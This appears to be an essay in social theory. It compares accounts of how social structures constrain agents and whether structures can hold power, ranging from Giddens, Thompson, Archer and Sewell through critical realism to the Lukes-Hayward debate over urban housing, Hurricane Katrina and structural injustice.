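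Giddens distinguishes what an agent has done from what merely followed by asking what was more or less within the agent's control. Suppose a man switches on a light, which alerts a prowler, who runs into a policeman and spends a year in gaol. For Giddens, the man switched on the light and probably alerted the prowler, but he did not put the prowler in gaol, because that depended on too many other events. By the same test, the walkers whose new path bypassed the inn did not close it, although the innkeeper lost his passing trade, a resource, and with it some of his transformative capacity. Giddens can therefore describe a loss of power that no agent inflicts, but he has more trouble saying how severely such a loss limits someone.

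### The worker with one feasible option

Thompson thinks that Giddens, by stressing how structure enables people, underestimates how much it constrains them. He gives the example of a school-leaver whose only choices are a youth scheme and unemployment benefit. Rules of meaning can force people to speak intelligibly, and moral rules can make them fear punishment or guilt, but neither kind of rule explains why the school-leaver has only two choices. Thompson attributes that to the conditions under which industries survive or decline.

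Thompson makes a similar point about firms. The car maker Ford and the publisher Macmillan have different rules and resources, but both are capitalist enterprises. Thompson argues that they are capitalist because of a set of conditions that limits which rules a firm can have. These conditions are not another rule that staff follow, as a foreman follows the rule for dismissing an absentee. The bank in Steinbeck's novel is under a condition of this kind.

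Thompson's best-known objection concerns people who own no property and must work for a living. They can choose between jobs, but eventually they have to take one. If structure can reduce a worker's options to one, the worker could not have acted otherwise and, by Giddens's own definition, is no longer an agent. Structure and agency would then be opposites, with more of one meaning less of the other. In *Agency, Unlimited*, a review of both men's books, Gadacz (1987) shared the worry that objective constraints would turn Giddens's duality back into the dualism he wanted to escape.

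Giddens distinguishes between having one option and having one feasible option. The worker could refuse every job, but wanting to survive makes taking one the only reasonable option. Gadacz quotes Giddens's remark that structural constraint "always operates via agents' motives and reasons". A person who takes a miserable job is acting and can say why, whereas a person who blinks at a sudden movement is only reacting. Giddens complains that some sociologists ignore this difference and write as if social constraints moved people the way forces of nature do.

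Thompson replied that this rescues the worker's agency only by making agency impossible to lose. A person imagined without any wants could always do something else. Giddens accepts that even a prisoner gagged in solitary confinement remains an agent, since he could go on hunger strike or kill himself. Thompson considers such a concept of agency irrelevant for any practical purpose. He adds that every option depends on somebody's wants, because a course of action unrelated to anything a person wanted would not be an option for them.

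Giddens seems right that people who submit to a constraint can still be acting for reasons. This doesn't distinguish social constraints from natural ones, though he might have hoped it would. A fisherman who stays in harbour during a storm also has only one feasible option, given that he wants to live, and the storm is not a social structure.

His answer also gives little help in judging how much power the worker has. Suppose the only other factory in the fitter's town closes. The fitter can still refuse to work, so he is as much an agent as before. But he can no longer threaten to leave, and the supervisor knows it. To describe what he has lost, one has to compare his options before and after the closure and ask what each is worth to him. Thompson similarly wanted sociologists to study how options and wants differ by class, age and sex, and to treat freedom as a matter of degree.

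Giddens could adopt this proposal with little change to his theory, since he already says that subordinates' resources differ. His claim that agents can always act otherwise would then be a minimum condition for having power. It could not measure how much power an agent has, because the prisoner and his gaoler both meet it.

### Archer's charge of conflation

The British sociologist Margaret Archer (1995) had a more fundamental objection. She agreed that people and society shape each other, but she wanted to study how the two processes interact without collapsing them into one, and offered her approach as a direct challenge to Giddens. She called his mistake "central conflation". According to the review essay *Structure, Agency and the Internal Conversation*, she argued that theorists who treat structure and agency as constituting each other lose sight of the differences between them, and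 so can no longer investigate how one affects the other.

Her objection depends on time, because to show that something constrained a person, we need to know what it was like before that person acted. If structure exists only while people are using it, it seems to have no earlier state to describe. In *The Majority of Agents Are the Dead* (2024), Archer argues that we can separate structure from agency for analysis because they belong to different moments, and she criticises one self-declared central conflationist for considering only current practices.

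The bottling plant may show why this matters. Suppose its founder, who died years ago, built it on cheap land that only one bus serves, and left the firm to two nephews who do not speak to each other. None of the present staff chose the site or the owners. To explain why the fitter is late, or why nobody can get approval for a new capping machine, we have to describe what the staff inherited before we look at what they do about it.

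Giddens has a good answer to part of this. As Thompson reports, he accepts that institutions exist before the people who reproduce them, outlast them, and may withstand any individual's attempt to change them, so he does not claim that people create structure afresh each time they act. Structure may exist only because people use it, but those people need not be the ones it constrains. The founder's will, for example, still binds the firm because lawyers, registrars and bank clerks remember the law of inheritance and apply it.

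Defenders of duality also point out that its two sides can be interdependent but conceptually distinct, as Jackson does in writing about economic institutions. Archer takes a similar position in *Misrepresenting SAC as Dualism* (2024), where she says that two entities can be interdependent without being inseparable. Piiroinen (2014), in *For "Central Conflation"*, accepted her label and defended the view because individuals and society do depend on each other. According to *Morphogenesis in Complex Adaptive Sociocultural Systems* (2026), Giddens occasionally separates structures from actors for analysis, and Archer's error is to separate them more substantially.

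If these defenders are right, Archer's charge is mainly about method, unless one also accepts her claim that structures have emergent powers of their own. Giddens's theory allows a historian to describe the plant as it stood in January and then follow what its staff did until June, though Archer can fairly reply that the theory includes no instruction to do so.

### Sewell's revision

The site of the plant raises a problem that these defences do not settle. Giddens says that structure includes resources, but also that it is "virtual", with no existence in time and space apart from people's memories and practices. Yet a factory is a material thing that stands in a particular street whether or not anyone remembers it. The American historian and social theorist William Sewell noticed that critics had attacked Giddens's concept of rules but had paid little attention to his concept of resources.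 Sewell (1992) argued in *A Theory of Structure* that the theory contradicts itself here. Either structure is not wholly virtual, or it does not include resources.

Sewell rejects the solution of saying that structure consists only of rules and that resources are among its effects, because it would make rules the only thing that gives social life its form and would reduce people to actors reciting a script. He still takes it seriously, because material things often owe their social power to rules. Among the Kwakiutl people of the Pacific coast of Canada, chiefs accumulated stacks of Hudson Bay blankets. By themselves the blankets could only keep people warm, but a chief who gave them away at a potlatch, a ceremonial distribution of gifts, could gain prestige, marriage alliances, military support and labour.

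He keeps both rules and resources but drops the claim that all structure is virtual. In his account, structure consists of virtual schemas, his broader term for Giddens's rules, and actual resources. They form a structure only when each sustains the other over time. People who pass through a factory learn from its gate, time clock and assembly line what the labour contract requires of them. People eventually abandon a schema that brings them no resources, and resources decay if no schema directs their use.

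Sewell's revision gives Giddens's defenders a better answer to Archer. The bottling plant's time clock hangs on the wall on Sunday, when nobody is using it, and a researcher can examine it, the wage records and the share register before Monday's shift begins. Part of the structure therefore exists before the conduct it constrains. But this also means Giddens can no longer say without qualification that structure exists only in memory and practice. The revision doesn't fully answer Thompson either, because it is still unclear which schema or resource makes both Ford and Macmillan capitalist. The sociologist Healy argued in *Conceptualising constraint* that another attempt to repair the theory failed because it kept the definition of structure as rules and resources, though he also found Archer's account of how agents relate to structures unclear.

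Sewell also explains why structures change. People can carry a schema into a new setting, like an entrepreneur investing in an unfamiliar market, and they can't be sure what resources they will gain or lose. They can also interpret the same resource in different ways. Workers may learn from a factory to respect private property, or they may learn that production is a joint effort and so question why one person should own the factory. For Sewell, agency is the ability to extend schemas to new contexts and to use resources in ways they weren't meant for.

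Everyone has some of this ability, and Sewell agrees with Giddens that even the most oppressed people control some resources. But he says much more plainly than Giddens that agency differs in extent. The president of Chad has far less influence on global environmental policy than the president of Russia, because they occupy similar positions in very different systems. Sewell supplies some of what Thompson had asked for by tying the extent of a person's agency to the schemas they know and the resources they can use.

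His account suggests another way people can lose power without anyone taking it from them. Suppose a chief's neighbours, each for private reasons, gradually lost interest in potlatches. He would still own all his blankets, but they would no longer bring him allies or labour.

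## Critical realism: powers that depend on social positions and wholes

Giddens held that only agents have power, although they can exercise it only by using rules and resources. Critical realists agree that agents need structures, but they also attribute causal powers to structures themselves. The British philosopher Roy Bhaskar founded the school in the 1970s. Its social theorists include Margaret Archer, who thought Giddens had merged structure with agency, and Dave Elder-Vass, who has tried to explain how a group could have powers that its members lack.

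### Causal powers and emergent powers

A causal power is something a thing can do because of its make-up, whether or not it is doing it. Elder-Vass, quoted in Carrigan (2014), gives the example of a dog's power to bark. A sleeping dog still has this power because its lungs, throat and brain still fit together in the right way. A power is also different from whatever gives rise to it. Robert Archer (1999), in *Structure, Agency and the Sociology of Education*, quotes Bhaskar's comparison with a car, whose acceleration depends on its engine but is not the engine.

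Realists therefore don't measure power by counting how often someone uses it. A judge who has never jailed anyone for contempt can still do so, and the barristers in her court behave accordingly.

In *Emergence and the Realist Account of Cause*, Elder-Vass (2005) calls a power emergent if a whole has it but its parts do not, either singly or together without the relations that make them into that whole. Firefighters can put out a fire with water but not with separate supplies of hydrogen and oxygen. He contrasts emergent powers with "resultant" properties such as mass, which one can work out by adding up the masses of the parts. He uses the word "heaps" for collections with no emergent powers, such as all the rice in China or a fence with a post box attached to it.

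Emergence in this sense is a relation between a whole and its parts at a single moment. Hydrogen and oxygen compose water rather than cause it. Elder-Vass sees nothing mysterious in emergent powers, since chemists can explain why ice floats by describing its atoms and the bonds between them. He doubts that any power is impossible to explain in this way, even in principle.

Giddens objected to such comparisons because copper and tin exist before anyone mixes them into bronze, whereas competent people don't exist before they have relations with one another. He is right about society as a whole, but his objection is weaker for a particular firm or choir, whose members had lives before they joined and still have lives outside it.

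### What people inherit

Bhaskar wanted to avoid two views of society. In the first, which he associated with Weber, individuals make society through their choices. In the second, which he associated with Durkheim, society is a thing that stands over individuals and shapes them. Critical Realism Network's *Thinking about the re emergence of emergence in social theory* (2015) calls the first view voluntarism and the second reification, the mistake of treating a social relation as an object.

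Bhaskar's own view, which he called the transformational model of social activity, starts from the fact that everyone is born into a society that already has institutions such as marriage and money. People reproduce or change what they find, much as a sculptor works with the stone and tools at hand, but usually they do so unintentionally. In Bhaskar's example, people don't marry to keep the nuclear family going or work to sustain capitalism, but their marrying and working have these results.

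Bhaskar thought it mattered a good deal whether social structures are emergent, writing that "emancipation depends upon explanation depends upon emergence" (quoted by Elder-Vass). People who misidentify the source of a constraint are unlikely to remove it. Bhaskar had this practical problem in mind, and Steinbeck's farmer faces it when he wants to know whom to shoot.

Archer turned Bhaskar's model into a method for studying change. Understanding Society's *The social world as morphogenesis* (2012) explains that she divides history into cycles with three phases. In structural conditioning, people inherit situations from earlier people. In social interaction, they pursue their own concerns within those situations. In structural elaboration, their actions alter the structure, often in ways that none of them wanted, and the result conditions the next cycle. Archer calls a cycle morphogenesis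 if it changes the structure and morphostasis if it leaves the structure as it was.

In *The theory and application of critical realist philosophy and morphogenetic methodology*, Lipscomb (2009) applied the method to a hospice in central England. The initial conditions included the hospice's relations with the National Health Service and the Department of Health, which staff described as hostile. These relations gave senior managers an interest in renaming the hospice a "specialist palliative care unit", which they did. The change sharpened existing disagreements among the clinical staff about the hospice's purpose. Lipscomb, a nurse, thought other approaches might have missed some of these relations, but he conceded that Bhaskar's and Archer's claims about what existed were less secure than he had first believed. Researchers can evidently use the three phases without settling whether structures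 have powers of their own.

Archer's best-known illustration is a literacy campaign in Cuba. *Towards a Sociology of Learning* (Dyke, 2014) gives a version in which each literate person teaches one illiterate person a year, learning to read takes a year, and the target is 95 per cent literacy because 100 per cent would be unrealistic. The example compares starting literacy rates of 5, 15 and 25 per cent.

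Under these rules the number of readers doubles every year. If a share *s* of the population can read at the start, the share after *t* years is *s* × 2^*t*, until pupils run out. The country reaches its target when *t* = log₂(0.95/*s*), which is about 4.2 years from a start of 5 per cent, 2.7 years from 15 per cent and 1.9 years from 25 per cent. Since nobody can finish a course in less than a year, the campaigns would last five, three and two years.

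Even if everyone in the 5 per cent country wants universal literacy, they will have to wait more than twice as long as people in the 25 per cent country. The officials who failed to build schools may be dead. Present agents have some control over the delay, because it depends on how many people each reader teaches. If each reader taught ten people instead of one, the 5 per cent country would pass its target in the second year. But the 25 per cent country would pass it in the first, so the inherited difference would shrink without disappearing.

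Carrigan (2013), in *Spatio-temporality and Social Structure*, identifies a difficulty in Archer's account. She describes structures as the result of past interaction, yet says that they influence people now. Past actions are over, so something that exists today must carry their influence. In the literacy example, that is the number of people who can read. By Elder-Vass's definition, this number is resultant, not emergent. He puts distributions within a population in the same class as mass, because one finds them by counting. An individualist could therefore accept every step of the literacy calculation. The example supports Archer's claim that the past limits what present agents can do, but not the further claim that structures have emergent powers.

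### Positions and organised wholes

Critical realists make two claims about social power that are easy to confuse. The first is that agents have powers because of their social positions. The political theorist Jeffrey Isaac made this claim in *Power and Marxist Theory* (1987), where he defined social power as the capacities to act that agents have because of the lasting relations in which they take part. A teacher can set work and award marks because of the relation between teachers and pupils. She has this power even on a day when the class ignores her. Isaac was arguing against political scientists who identified power with one person's success in changing another's behaviour. Their definition implies that the teacher has no power on such a day.

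Robert Archer's example comes from five months he spent in a junior school that government inspectors had found seriously deficient. About ten months after their visit, advisers from the local education authority carried out a similar inspection and wrote a report for the school's governors. The head and the deputy head had half an hour to read it first. The deputy told Archer that she disagreed with about six things in it. She and the head could ask for corrections of fact, but they could not challenge the advisers' judgements.

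They could have resigned, with some harm to their careers. Robert Archer argues that such penalties come from the relations between positions, not from the qualities of the people who hold them, because a role's obligations remain when one person replaces another. The advisers in his case may have been formidable, but timid advisers would have had the same right to the final say.

The second claim is that organised groups have powers as wholes. Elder-Vass (2010) argues that sociologists should attribute effects to the particular groups that produce them, rather than to "society" or to structure in the abstract. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he recognises two kinds of emergent social property. Some, such as a boss's power to hire and fire, belong to individuals because they are part of a group. These are close to what Isaac had in mind. Others, such as a government's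 power to introduce a tax, belong to the group itself.

His examples of the second kind go well beyond governments, and Hansson Wahlberg (2014) collects several in *Elder-Vass on the Causal Power of Social Structures*. People committed with one another to endorsing and enforcing a norm form what Elder-Vass calls a norm circle, which has the power to make its members conform more than they otherwise would. A queue has the power to give people access to a service one at a time, with less conflict than there might have been. A workshop can produce more nails than its workers could if each worked alone.

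Suppose the workshop's ten nail-makers leave one by one for better wages in different towns. Each keeps all their skills, and nobody has taken anything from the village, but no one there can make as many nails as the workshop did. Adding up what each of the ten can do alone would not reveal this loss.

Isaac's claim is compatible with most forms of individualism, because he attributes power to agents and many individualists count a social role as a property of the person who has it. It conflicts only with the strict version that bans institutional terms from explanations, because "teacher" is an institutional term.

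Elder-Vass's claim about wholes conflicts with the view that only individual persons have causal powers. It also conflicts with the broader view that all power belongs to agents, but only for wholes that aren't agents. A government is a group agent, so anyone who accepts group agents can accept that it has the power to tax. A queue or a norm circle, however, may have no procedure for making decisions, so if either has power, some power doesn't belong to agents.

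But storms also have causal powers in the realist sense, so having such powers is not enough for the kind of power a landlord has over a tenant. A realist can reasonably say that a norm circle differs from a storm because its members could change what they enforce, but that distinction depends on what agents could do.

Other realists have also criticised Elder-Vass's emphasis on groups. Porpora (2007), in *On Elder-Vass*, argues that he concedes too much to individualism and emphasises social rules at the expense of social relations. This matters for cases like the bank that must show a profit or close. Competing banks are related because each limits what the others can afford to do, but they don't have to share a commitment to any norm of competition. It is hard to say which organised whole would have the power in such a case. Isaac could avoid the question by saying that each bank has less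 power to spare its tenants than it would have without rivals.

### Harré, Varela and King

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Rom Harré, the philosopher whose theory of causal powers had influenced Bhaskar. Writing with Charles Varela in 1996, he argued that in social life only people are "powerful particulars", meaning individual things that can make something happen. Harré did not deny that social structures exist. In a passage that Mouzelis quotes in *Social causation* (2007), Harré described rules as "amongst the tools or means that people use" to keep order in what they do together. On this view, people use property law to evict a tenant, and the law itself does not cause the eviction.

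Mouzelis replies with one of Harré's own examples, a game of rugby. No player can score, however fast he runs, unless rules define scoring, so the result depends on structures as well as people. Players also bring dispositions from their upbringing. One may have learned to play cautiously and another aggressively, and these habits belong neither to the rules nor to what is unique about each man. Mouzelis concludes that Harré cannot separate people from structures as neatly as he wants, because some structure is inside the people.

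The first part of this reply is weak because showing that a thing is necessary for an outcome doesn't show that it has a power to produce it. Nobody can score without a ball either, and Harré could call both the ball and the rules equipment. The point about dispositions is better, but a disposition to play aggressively is still a fact about a player, and Harré's opponents wanted to show that some powers belong to something other than people.

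The two sides may be closer in practice than they appear. Harré wrote that if critical realists meant only that patterns arise from what people say and do, and then constrain individuals, there would hardly be a dispute. But Mouzelis insists that the causal powers of structures are radically different from those of actors. Still, neither would deny that a tenant can face a constraint that nobody is deliberately imposing on him.

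According to the reading notes in To Prove Nothing (2008), the sociologist Anthony King criticizes three kinds of emergence in Archer's work, which he calls numerical, relational and bureaucratic. He argues that each can be reduced to what individuals did at some moment. Cuban literacy is an example of the numerical kind. King argues that a low literacy rate results from what other people did in the past, and that describing it as a structure adds nothing.

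King doesn't think of himself as an individualist in the ordinary sense. He traces effects to individuals in the plural and emphasises their interactions. Social Theory Applied's *Where do you go beyond structure and agency* (2013) quotes him as saying that agency "is not the property of the individual" but arises in social relations. He criticises Archer and her allies for imagining isolated people facing a remote structure, because he thinks people face only other people.

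Archer can accept King's account of where the literacy rate came from and still disagree about its importance. One girl might be unable to learn to read because her father forbids it, and another because the nearest teacher is forty miles away, owing to decisions officials made before she was born. Both obstacles result from what people did, but the first girl's father could change his mind this afternoon, whereas nobody could put a teacher in the second girl's village that quickly. King's point counts against the idea that a structure is a separate thing with its own powers, but not against the claim that people can lack power because of what people who are now dead did.

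That leaves Archer with a weaker position than the one she defended. Le Boutillier (2008), in *Dualism and duality An examination of the structure-agency debate*, argues that her theory requires proof that social structures exist as things in their own right, and that neither she nor Bhaskar has supplied it. He adds that Giddens never committed himself to a claim that needed such proof.

### The exclusion argument

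The most general objection to emergent social powers began in the philosophy of mind, where critics asked whether thoughts can cause anything if brain cells already cause everything that thoughts are supposed to cause. Hansson Wahlberg uses it against Elder-Vass. In the nail workshop, the argument goes, the workers' coordinated actions are enough to produce every nail. If the workshop is something distinct from the workers and their relations, then either it contributes nothing or each nail has two complete causes, as when a man is hit at the same moment by two bullets that would each have killed him. It is hard to believe that every product of every firm has two complete causes, so the workshop apparently contributes nothing.

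Elder-Vass replies that the workshop consists of the workers and the relations between them, so someone who credits "these ten people, organised in this way" with making the nails has credited the workshop under another description. He also distinguishes explaining a power from explaining it away. A chemical explanation of why ice floats, for example, does not show that ice doesn't exist.

According to Hansson Wahlberg, an individualist can accept all of this reply. Even Elster, a committed individualist, wrote that "interaction is of the essence of social life". Hansson Wahlberg and Elder-Vass apply different tests. Elder-Vass compares the ten workers in the workshop with the same ten working separately, and the workshop passes because the organised workers make more nails. Hansson Wahlberg keeps the workers organised as they are and asks whether the workshop makes any nails in addition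 to theirs. It does not, and it is hard to imagine an organisation that would.

He also doubts that a group can be identical with its members and their relations, since a company is one thing and its employees are many. A state also survives the birth or death of a citizen, but the collection of people who make it up on a given day does not. If Elder-Vass gives up the identity claim for these reasons, the group is again distinct from its members, and the exclusion argument applies.

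Hansson Wahlberg treats the social examples the same way. In a queue, people standing next to one another do all the causing. The members of a norm circle will conform if they have the right beliefs and commitments, even if they are wrong to think they belong to a larger entity. A manager who tells an employee that she is fired doesn't cause a dismissal, because in those circumstances saying so is the dismissal. This last point is correct, but it doesn't show that the manager lacks power. The employee will get no wages next month, an effect that comes about because the payroll clerk, the bank and eventually the courts all treat the manager's words as binding.

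Realists could also reply with List and Spiekermann's account of causes as difference-makers. If the workshop would have produced just as many nails with ten other workers, then its output depends on how it is organised rather than on who works there, even though the particular workers' actions may be sufficient for the nails. This reply works only for effects that would survive a change of personnel, so it would not apply to a workshop whose output depends on one gifted foreman.

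Understanding Society's *Downward causation* (2018) defends the more modest position that individuals generate all social phenomena but institutions still have real effects on what individuals do. Opponents answer that such effects are only the combined workings of individuals. To turn this answer into an exclusion argument, they need a level at which every event already has a sufficient cause. The level of individual people does not qualify, because droughts and broken machines also affect what happens there. Physics is a more plausible candidate, but if physical causes rule out a company as a cause, they also rule out its employees, who consist of cells and molecules. Anyone who believes that the tractor driver ploughs up the dooryard because he wants to feed his children must reject some step in the argument, and may then be unable to use it to deny that the bank is a cause.

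## Lukes and Hayward on power without a powerful agent

Even if critical realists are right that structures have causal powers, it doesn't follow that a zoning law has power over a tenant in the way a landlord does. Steven Lukes and the political theorist Clarissa Hayward approach the question of whether structures can have power over people by asking what people want a concept of power for. In their 2008 dialogue, they agree that structures never fully determine what people do, that people can exercise power without meaning to, and that studying power partly means criticising limits on freedom. They disagree about cases in which people's freedom is plainly limited but nobody seems responsible.

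### Three purposes

Lukes starts from the political philosopher Peter Morriss's claim that people talk about power in three contexts. In practical contexts, they want to know what they and others can do, as when the CIA needs to know whom to bribe. In moral contexts, they want to know whom to hold responsible. In evaluative contexts, they want to judge a society by the power and freedom its citizens have.

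According to Lukes (2005), in the second edition of *Power*, Morriss thought that power bears on responsibility mainly by providing excuses. For example, a suspect who was in another city on the night of a burglary could not have committed it. In evaluating societies, Morriss distinguished two complaints citizens might make: that they cannot meet their own needs, and that they are subject to the power of others. They may have reason to make the first but not the second. If they would have had more power under different arrangements, he thought, that is enough to condemn the society, whether or not anyone intended or foresaw the harm.

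Lukes agrees that powerful people are not behind every case of powerlessness, and he calls the assumption that they are "the paranoid fallacy". But he thinks Morriss separates the two complaints too sharply, because landlords and officials often keep people powerless, some deliberately and others by neglect. He also suggests that people see powerlessness as an injustice rather than bad luck because they believe somebody could reduce it. In the dialogue he adds a political purpose to Morriss's three. Citizens hold officials to account partly because of what they did and partly to influence what they do next.

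Morriss's evaluative purpose supports Hayward's position more than Lukes's. If one reason to study power is to judge social arrangements, and a critic can do that without finding anyone to blame, then the study of power can include cases where no one is to blame. But Morriss was concerned with how much power citizens have, which is a fact about agents, so one can share his concern without attributing power to the arrangements themselves.

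### Agents who could have made a difference

For Lukes, only agents have power, but these may be individuals or collectives such as states, associations and social movements. Agents can have power they never use, and power whose effects they don't intend. They can also affect people by doing nothing. A councillor who has never thought about rents may have power over tenants if she could have got more flats built.

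Lukes describes the typical power of human agents as "two-way", a term from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, because they can choose whether to use it. A person holding a match can decide not to strike it, whereas fire has no choice about burning dry wood. Lukes concludes that agents who cannot act otherwise are powerless and merely transmit the dictates of the structures that constrain them. He admits that people will dispute when this is so, because deciding takes judgement as well as facts.

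A person may be able to act otherwise without being able to change the outcome. Steinbeck's tractor driver, for example, can climb down but can't save the house. Lukes usually has in mind the more demanding condition, the ability to change the outcome, since he says the language of power becomes appropriate when specifiable actors, separately or together, can make a difference and people can therefore hold them to account.

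Lukes calls such agents powerful because they are responsible, which seems to be the wrong way round. He himself points out that someone can be legally responsible for a company's bankruptcy because of the office they hold, without having done anything to cause it. Such a person may have had no power to prevent it. It would be clearer to say that people who could have made a difference are often responsible because they had that power.

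### Housing in older American cities

Lukes and Hayward both discuss the shortage of decent, affordable housing for poor and black residents of older American cities. Lukes, who introduced the case in *Power*, treats the shortage as structural insofar as it results from many people independently pursuing their own interests, and as a matter of power insofar as identifiable people could have made a difference and did not. Hayward fills in the history to test this distinction, and their answers diverge as the history proceeds.

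Hayward's history begins with the Federal Housing Administration's New Deal mortgage programme. The agency insured home loans, which lowered down payments and interest rates and enabled many white working-class families to buy a house for the first time. It rated a property favourably only if the surrounding neighbourhood was racially segregated. Hayward reports that the agency insured the mortgages on nearly a third of new American housing up to the early 1960s, and that less than two per cent of those mortgages went to African Americans. She accepts that a model in which some agents exercise power over others works reasonably well here. By Lukes's criterion it is also a clear case of power, because officials wrote these rules and could have written different ones.

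Hayward argues that the programme also gave white families an interest in property values that were tied to race once they owned houses in all-white neighbourhoods, and that this interest outlasted the rules that had created it.

Lukes and Hayward also agree that a landlord who turns away black tenants exercises power, and so does a suburban official who bans blocks of flats. But Hayward wants to examine the official's own situation too. The official's voters already live in the suburb, so people who could live there only by renting a flat have no vote. She must also compete with neighbouring suburbs for businesses and affluent residents. A more generous successor would face the same voters and the same competition. Lukes agrees that these constraints limit the official's power, but he insists that she has some.

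They disagree about the next stage, when factories and middle-class white families left the cities. Nobody coordinated these moves, but together they eroded the cities' tax base just as many African Americans were arriving from the rural South in need of homes. Hayward expects most people to blame the landlord who discriminates but not a mother who moves her family to the suburbs. Lukes argues that, to the extent that the housing shortage came from such uncoordinated moves, its explanation is structural and does not involve power.

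Hayward includes these moves in the study of power because their effects are unequal, have social causes and can be remedied. Governments and investors had put money into the new suburbs and withdrawn it from the cities, and they could have done otherwise. In *On power and responsibility*, Hayward (2006) judges such arrangements by a democratic standard, under which power relations are more legitimate the more they enable the people they affect to help reshape them. By this standard, a suburb's zoning law is flawed even if everyone who voted for it only wanted a quiet street, because the people it keeps out had no say in it.

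By 2008, Hayward writes, no federal agency discriminated in mortgage lending. But suburbs still controlled their own land and spent their taxes on their own residents, so people who could afford to move could escape a city's problems by crossing a municipal boundary. Hayward calls the resulting inequality an effect of power, even if everyone involved is only looking after their own interests. Lukes asks who could change it. He says that officials who could challenge exclusionary zoning, or extend one decision-making body's authority over several municipalities, are powerful to the extent that they could realistically improve access to housing, even if they did nothing to cause the problem.

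### Katrina and the excuse of "the system"

Lukes fears that people with power will escape responsibility by blaming the system. His example is Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. Federal defence officials hesitated to send combat troops because they understood the Constitution to require state and local officials to respond first. One of them, Paul McHale, granted that the Pentagon could physically have moved troops in without the governor's consent, but asked whether anyone would have wanted that on their conscience. Meanwhile, a sheriff in Michigan, Warren Evans, ignored his own governor's plea to wait for formal requests before sending supplies and a rescue team.

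Lukes uses the sheriff to show that not everyone in authority felt bound by procedure. The comparison is a little unfair to the Pentagon, since a county rescue team doesn't raise the same constitutional questions as soldiers enforcing the law. Still, McHale's remark supports Lukes's main point, because it describes a choice that officials made for reasons, and a critic can ask whether those reasons were good enough.

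President Bush accepted responsibility in a televised speech, but Lukes complains that he never accounted for his administration's inaction during the critical days. Others denounced "the blame game", and *Time* called the disaster a "system failure" on its cover. Two years later, rents in the city had nearly doubled, and the housing authority had approved demolishing 4,000 damaged public housing units. A federal spokesman said it was up to individuals to find somewhere suitable. Lukes prefers the analysis of Martha Kegel, who directed a group of agencies for the homeless. She argued that the federal government owed people housing assistance because its badly designed levees had caused most of the destruction of affordable homes.

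Hayward agrees that talk of structural constraint can help guilty people evade blame, but she doesn't think it has to. She also describes the opposite danger. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout defended dividing cities into many municipalities because people can then move to the one whose taxes and services they prefer. A modern follower of Tiebout could admit that poor black families end up with the worst of everything, but argue that nothing is wrong because nobody intended this. Anyone who looks only for culprits will find that argument hard to answer.

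Tiebout's follower might add that structures don't determine what people do, since some poor families find good homes. Hayward answers that discriminating landlords don't determine where people live either. They make decent housing harder to find, and both she and Lukes consider that enough for domination. She argues that zoning laws have a similar effect, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss them because some people find good homes despite them. This is a good reply to the follower, but it doesn't refute Lukes, who distinguishes the landlord from the law because the landlord can decide to stop discriminating.

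### Responsibility without fault

Hayward also needs to show that people can be responsible for an outcome that was nobody's fault, and for this she relies on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. In a 2003 lecture, *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young described Sandy, a sales clerk with two children whose building a developer has bought to turn into condominiums. Sandy spends more than three hours a day on buses to and from work. After two months of searching, she settles for a one-bedroom flat that she can reach only by car. The landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent, which she cannot pay because she has spent her savings on the car, and she now faces homelessness.

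Sandy has done nothing wrong, but Young denies that her predicament is simply bad luck, because a city with a healthy market economy and little non-profit housing will predictably have too few cheap homes. Blaming the man who sold the building makes no sense either, since landlords have no legal or customary duty to find flats for former tenants. Brokers, planners, lenders and young professionals who wanted to live near the centre all contributed, and nobody can trace Sandy's troubles to any one of them.

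Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. Under this model, we connect a particular agent's action to a harm, treat the harm as a departure from an acceptable normal state, and usually absolve everyone else. She thinks the model is indispensable for cases such as a bank that refuses to lend in black neighbourhoods. But where the normal state is itself unjust, she adds political responsibility. People bear it because they take part in the processes that produce the injustice, even if they have followed every rule. It concerns the future more than the past, and people meet it by joining with others to change those processes. Sandy shares this responsibility, since she has a strong interest in change and knows from experience how the housing market works.

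One objection is that this makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Young replies that people can decide what to do by considering how they are connected to an injustice, how much power they have over it, whether they benefit from it, and what interest they have in changing it. An affluent tenant in a renovated building, for example, benefits a good deal but has less influence than a zoning official, so the tenant's task may be to put pressure on the official. Young also argues that accusations make people defensive when they need to cooperate, which is plausible, although she gives no evidence for it.

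Young therefore gives Hayward a way to connect structural constraints with responsibility. But when Young asks how much power someone has, she means the influence people and organisations have because of their positions. Her argument doesn't require structures to have power, so Lukes can accept it as it stands. He and Hayward both endorse political responsibility in the dialogue.

### Bates and later replies

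The British political scientist Stephen Bates thought that Lukes and Hayward had both misunderstood structure. In *Re-structuring Power* (2010), he argued that neither fully shows how power exists in both structures and agents, so each leaves some cases unexplained. Vogler's Munich bachelor's thesis, *Eine kritische Auseinandersetzung mit Stephen Bates Weiterentwicklung* (2013), sets out Bates's criticisms in detail.

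Bates objects that Lukes overlooks the role of structure once he has identified a responsible agent. Vogler illustrates this with a government under pressure to cut spending because its population is changing. The government can choose which services to cut, or borrow instead, so Lukes would call it powerful and responsible. But it faces this choice only because of the demographic change. Lukes can partially answer the objection because he says that an outcome is a matter of power only "to the extent" that agents could have made a difference. This allows the same outcome to be explained partly by power and partly by structure. It does not explain how much to attribute to each when both were necessary, as when a library would not have closed without both the demographic change and the government's decision.

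Bates makes three objections to Hayward. First, he argues that she uses "power" and "structure" for the same thing. In an earlier book she defined power as a network of boundaries that limits what is socially possible for everyone, and replacing "power" with "structures" in that definition would not change its meaning. Second, he argues that she comes close to determinism by claiming that power produces the agent. Third, he argues that her account of structures as durable meanings and expectations leaves out the relations between social positions. If people change their expectations while those relations stay the same, he warns, they may only hide from themselves how unfree they are. For example, a town's residents might stop thinking of renters as undesirable, but renters might still be unable to afford a flat there.

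Bates's own view is a version of critical realism. He defines power as a capacity and holds that both structures and agents have it. He understands structures as systems of relations among positions. He borrows his definition of power from Rom Harré, who later denied that anything in social life except people has causal powers. Vogler considers Bates's theory an improvement on both Lukes and Hayward, but thinks it doesn't make clear how the powers of structures compare with those of agents, or what part intention plays in power.

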